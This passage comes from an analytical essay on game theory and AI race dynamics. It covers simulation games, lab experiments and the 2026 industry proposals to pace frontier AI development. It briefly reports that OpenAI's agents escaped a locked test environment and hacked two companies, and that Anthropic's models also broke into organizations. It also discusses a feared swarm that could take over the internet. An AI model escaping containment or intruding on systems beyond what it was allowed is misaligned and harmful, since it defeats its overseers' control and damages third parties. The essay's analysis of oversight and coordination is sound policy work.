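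One result does support an earlier warning about reassurance. In games of chicken, the researchers told six of the models that the players had exchanged messages or signed a contract. The rate of mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. The contract was only a sentence in the instructions, so this doesn't show how a company would treat a legally enforceable one.

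### Acting out a crisis

Simulation games give players many more options than Safe and Unsafe. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, they divide up their research effort and take political actions, some in secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

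Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. As a group, the players knew far more about the subject than Prolific volunteers did.

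When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own plans. Deception was common. For example, a team might sign a treaty to stop advancing AI and then continue in secret. Rivals often began negotiating only near the end and usually failed to agree on terms. When they did sign a hurried agreement, one side often broke it. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best chance of a good outcome came from recognizing the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification.

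That fits the theory of repeated games, but the 43 games played can't show that early agreements cause better outcomes. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. They compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in record forms for only 17 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

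Some of the recurring events also follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments kept falling behind. The rules allowed secret moves, and players who cheated lost nothing when the session ended. To test whether early agreements help, the facilitators would have to randomly assign groups to negotiate on either the first or the last turn, and have judges score the results without knowing which groups had negotiated early.

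The games are better for finding moves that a payoff table leaves out. Teams stole each other's models, and governments that were losing sometimes used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. An agreement that covers only testing and release dates would address neither problem.

### From a £2 prize to a boardroom

A director deciding whether to delay a model has much more at stake than a volunteer playing for £2, and also has legal duties, expert staff and weeks to decide. These differences could make cooperation more or less likely. More time and advice might help a board see the value of lasting cooperation, but they might also help it find the single Unsafe step that wins the race.

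The volunteers had to press a button marked Unsafe, whereas a company's managers can tell themselves that two months of tests are as good as three. That difference would make real companies more careless than the volunteers. On the other hand, a company's board might hold back to protect the public, while a volunteer's Unsafe choice could take points and the prize from the rival but harmed nobody outside the race. An experimenter could test whether the risk of harming outsiders makes players more careful by taking money from a charity whenever a player had a setback.

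After every round, the volunteers learned exactly what their rival had done, an advantage no AI developer has. They still chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that fast detection isn't enough to secure cooperation when players have made no promise to each other and cheating carries no penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether slower detection would have led to more Unsafe choices, since everyone had the same information.

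### An experiment on detection lag

An experiment to find that out could keep most of the same race and change one thing.

1. Before the race, both players in each pair promise to choose Safe, so that an Unsafe choice breaks an agreement.
2. A computer assigns each pair at random to one of two groups, and both groups play on the same days.
3. Players in one group learn their rival's choice after every round. Players in the other learn it four rounds later.
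4. The screen hides progress and points for the same length of time. Otherwise a player who chose Safe and earned 0.6 points instead of 1 would know at once that its rival had chosen Unsafe.
5. The race lasts at least ten rounds, so that late news can still affect what players do.

If the players' choices varied about as much as in the 2026 experiment, around 90 pairs in each of the two groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. That is about 360 people, slightly more than finished that experiment.

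The result is hard to predict because faster news should discourage the first breach, but it also spreads careless play sooner if people copy their rivals. The researchers should therefore decide in advance to count Unsafe choices by players who have no news of a breach separately from Unsafe choices that follow such news.

A second round could replace the volunteers with small teams of people whose job is to approve product releases. If reporting breaches faster again led to fewer first breaches but more copying, an agreement would need both quick reports and a rule against retaliating before an assessor confirms the breach.

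## A worked case: the 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Between July and December 2026, the leading AI developers paused some of their own work, called for the whole industry to slow down, and kept releasing models. We can use their conduct as a real case for trying to find what would make competing developers cooperate on safety.

### From a dropped pledge to a call for pacing

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs at each level of capability. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. In the five-factor framework, this means Anthropic would pause only when its exposure was low.

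On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several AI companies published their statement on pacing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Because the employees asked only for the option to slow down, OpenAI could endorse the idea as a company without changing its plans.

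In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 11 September, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

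Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. He proposed three steps:

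1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed and promised to bring in evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that companies could keep new capabilities from the public while research itself was unlikely to slow. Hassabis expressed support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to the company's decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI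 Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The two governments then took smaller steps. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

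### What the companies had done by early December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and broader pacing of the frontier. He also described what Anthropic had already done. OpenAI published its own essay on limits a few hours later.

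| Proposal | Done by 4 December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR is working inside Anthropic, and Apollo inside OpenAI on narrower terms | Whether a company has to keep its evaluators |
| Common standards | Six companies have signed the accord | Who sets a common limit and what happens to a company that exceeds it |
| A law on pace | Amodei has published an outline | Whether Congress will pass one and the president will sign it |
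| Coordination with China | The two governments have an incident channel and a dialogue | Whether either will accept a limit on pace |
| Restraint at Anthropic | The company has delayed its next model, set a waiting period for research use and paused general releases of new frontier models | Whether it will continue if rivals don't match it |
| Restraint at OpenAI | The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Which limits still apply |

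Evaluators have made the most progress, though some have less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Dozens of engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

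Six weeks is also short given how much faster the company now works. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops for six still advances about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before. Whether that counts as pacing depends on how much faster safety work has become.

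### Three decisions that look like one

A company can slow down by waiting longer to train a new model, to use that model to help with research, or to sell it. Anthropic's restraint in November covered all three, while Musk's suggestion covers only sales.

A company that stops selling new models but keeps building them gives up revenue without removing the danger from internal use. Rivals also find it harder to track the company's progress, because released models are their best evidence of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a longer gap between developing a capability and deploying it makes secret racing more profitable. A promise to hold back releases could therefore make a promise to slow research harder to keep.

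### Which game the companies are in

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work without a promise from anyone else. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but a player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma would never do this. Each pause may have saved the company more than it lost. Suppose stopping for six weeks costs a company 5 in lost sales and prevents expected losses of 8 from another break-in. The company does better by stopping, whatever its rivals do, so the game is harmony and the companies don't need an agreement to stop.

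Suppose a year's delay costs a company 40 in lost sales if rivals keep going, and prevents expected losses of only 15, because the easiest faults are fixed in the first few weeks. No company would then delay alone. If all of them slowed together, they would avoid most of the lost sales, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. The game would be a stag hunt if each company then preferred to stay slow, and a prisoner's dilemma if each preferred to speed up again and take the others' customers.

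The leaders' stated beliefs suggest a stag hunt. Amodei called handing AI the whole job of building the next model "dangerous and ill-advised". OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A company that means this gains nothing by reaching that point first. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that sincerely intends to stop before the last stage might still race through all the earlier ones.

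Trump's remark suggests the opposite. A president who thinks winning decides everything will want his country to race even if China stops. That puts the two governments in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock if he would also rather have both countries race than both hold back. Yet both governments agreed to report incidents to each other, so they seem to share at least some fear of accidents.

### What each proposal would change

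| Proposal | Factor it mainly moves | What the models warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Trust, and advantage if someone acts on their findings | News of a rival's capability can speed up a close race |
| White House accord | Trust, slightly | Careless companies can sign and change little |
| Legal waiting period | Exposure and advantage, because it binds rivals too | Developers beyond the law's reach keep going |
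| Common capability limits | Trust, and exposure if someone enforces them | Companies can improve in ways the scale misses |
| Export controls on chips | Exposure to Chinese rivals | A capable follower that fears losing may gamble |
| Incident channel with China | Beliefs about danger, which can lower advantage and make a shared race look worse | A player that trusts only itself may hurry |

Amodei believes reputation can also help. When new staff chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a careful company gains staff even when its rivals are careless, which reduces its exposure. But he concedes that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing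 the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify running both races at once.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help build later ones, although the model may do safety work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

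Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 134 days, so the company completes about 10 per cent fewer cycles a year. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait has a much larger effect.

| Time to build each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% fewer | 33% fewer | 43% fewer |
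| 30 days | 32% fewer | 67% fewer | 75% fewer |

A 60-day wait allows at most about six cycles a year, however fast research becomes. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison is apt because the wait slows research more as research speeds up. These percentages are upper limits, since the previous model can continue doing research during the wait. A company might also split one large advance into several smaller ones, none of which would legally count as a much more capable model.

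The same arithmetic shows why a company can't adopt a long wait alone. With a building time of 30 days, a company that waits 60 days completes one cycle while a rival that doesn't wait completes three. Its risk of falling behind grows just as the wait becomes most useful. Fourteen days may be roughly the longest a company can wait without a law, and even that could become too long.

### A common scale for capability

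On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how well they predict text. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and that no company cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A model that gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance every time has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

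Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns of its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore stay at the agreed limit and still make its models much more capable.

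Pachocki also conceded that companies would find their figures hard to compare. One reason is that different companies' models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 125, their average losses per piece are 2.0 and 1.6, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0. The second model looks better although it isn't. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but an assessor would have to keep that text secret so that nobody trained on it.

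Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's essay doesn't settle who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that exceeded them. Publishing the curves also has a drawback in a close race, because it lets each company estimate how near its rival is. An assessor would avoid this by confirming only that both companies were below a limit.

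### Whether rivals would find out in time

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's speed in October. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to training that had been due to start that month. Outsiders learned about both within weeks, so two months seems a fair guess for how long a broken promise might stay hidden.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier (a = 6, b = 0, c = 8, d = 3), a developer that discounts future payoffs only because the race might end will keep cooperating with a two-month lag unless it thinks the chance of someone winning outright each month is above 37 per cent. If racing in secret were worth 20 instead of 8, a monthly chance of just over 9 per cent would make it defect. A two-month lag is probably short enough in a contest for customers. It may be far too long if a short lead in self-improving AI decides the race, as some of the companies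 fear.

The quality of the evidence matters as well as its speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason for the redactions, but rivals still learned that Anthropic had doubled its speed and saw little that would help them judge how carefully it was working. A company inclined to hurry could easily take this as a reason to do so.

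### Did anyone follow?

A pause by one company is a small natural experiment in how its rivals respond. They might slow down too, speed up to overtake it, or ignore the pause.

In August it looked as though they had followed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement existed. But Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other organizations, so each company may have slowed down because of its own accidents rather than in response to the other. The lull ended in early September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

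Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Anthropic, reports that OpenAI paused again that month, at what OpenAI called a real competitive disadvantage, and that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI returned with GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. A company prepares a model months before release, so Google may have decided on its launches before OpenAI stopped, and their timing doesn't establish that Google took advantage of the pause.

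We can learn even less from the November delay. Both the last of Google's four models and GPT-6.2 Astra came out before Anthropic announced the delay, so neither could have been a response to it. OpenAI's essay on limits appeared hours afterwards and Kaplan's reply within a week, but publishing essays doesn't amount to slowing development.

Other pressures affected the pauses. In September, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run could have freed some computing power, whether or not that was one of its reasons for pausing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, enough to afford a delay in training. It disclosed the delay 11 days after the shares began trading.

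The public record shows that rivals kept releasing models, but not whether the pauses changed their plans. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors slow down too, while Gan's predicts that they do so only partly. To choose between the two models, an assessor would need to know when each company planned to start its training runs, when it actually started them, and how it split computing power between safety and capabilities, both before and after each announcement. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to obtain some of this information.

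### How large a lead is safe?

Amodei wants democracies to slow down without letting China overtake them. He therefore combines pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorized copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He says the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. If the Americans delayed by a whole year and the Chinese kept their present speed, the Chinese would catch up or pull ahead. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A longer delay would be safer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models and so slowed down too, but this would need evidence.

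The formal models differ on whether widening the lead would help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader more careful. Stafford and colleagues warn that a capable follower may gamble to catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh warn that a leader far ahead has too much to lose by pacing.

Three facts would help decide between these predictions. The first is whether Chinese developers cut their testing or rush models into use when chip controls tighten. The second is whether the Chinese government sees losing the race as an intolerable threat or as a commercial setback. The third is whether American companies use a longer lead for safety work, which their records could show. Without these facts, the case for export controls as a safety measure depends heavily on the assumption that the leader will be careful.

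### Who would gain, and who is left out

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating developers who can afford armies of lawyers lets those developers write the rules and shut others out. Audits and licensed testing could well shut out newcomers, who have less money to pay for them. A waiting period on models that advance the frontier does nearly the opposite, because it slows whoever is ahead while companies that are catching up carry on as before. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the audits and testing in Amodei's plan than to the waiting period, which a legislature could adopt without a costly licensing scheme. Le Pogam also asks who would keep the regulator honest, which matters more under Amodei's plan because it gives officials the power to block a model.

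Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into the plan. A developer can't recall one after release, and no evaluator can monitor everyone who uses it. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign a public letter supporting open weights in July, though it said it had never advocated a ban. If open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a slowdown much longer than that would let them catch up unless it covered their developers too. The agreement would be weaker without those developers, but including them would mean restricting models that many researchers and small companies depend on.

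China also objects partly because it fears exclusion. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown would last only until the United States was safely ahead. An offer to share safety methods, or to relax some controls in return for verified limits, would be more credible, though American officials would probably see it as giving up the lead that allows the United States to slow down.

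Trump's refusal is the largest practical obstacle, because a president can veto a law on the pace of development and decline to support an antitrust waiver. He has accepted some safety measures, since he signed the accord and set up the channel with China. But the accord doesn't provide a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the meantime, state laws and lawsuits could provide some restraint by making carelessness more expensive for companies that operate in the United States, though they would do little about developers elsewhere. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

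### The factor that binds most tightly

Exposure is probably the main obstacle to a slowdown lasting months. The careful company loses customers, staff and possibly its place at the frontier, and nothing the companies or governments had done by early December would compensate it for those losses.

Low trust is the obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and evaluators could provide some of that information. But much of the distrust is justified. Zuckerberg has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't needed, Google keeps releasing models, and the president wants to win. Better information might only confirm that a company that slowed down would do so alone.

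Suppose a company thinks three rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of joining a slowdown and a fourth has only a 30 per cent chance. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four join is about 22 per cent. By the rule behind the five factors, improving the payoff from cooperating alone by one point then raises the company's incentive to cooperate about 3.5 times as much as reducing the advantage of defecting by one point. Even if the first three rivals were certain to join, the chance that all four join would be only 30 per cent, so more openness among the willing companies can't solve the problem.

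Protecting careful companies isn't enough if companies would still cheat on rivals they knew were holding back. It would turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, with each company waiting for another to slow down. A legal waiting period avoids this because it also removes the gain from cheating, at least for companies the law can reach. It is therefore a better choice than a subsidy for careful developers while it's uncertain which game the companies are in.

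The diagnosis is more likely right than wrong for the American companies, but it rests on public statements and a few short pauses, several of which followed the companies' own accidents. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a common limit and could each see that the other was keeping it, but one still abandoned it, advantage would be the better diagnosis. For the two governments, there is too little evidence to say which factor matters most.
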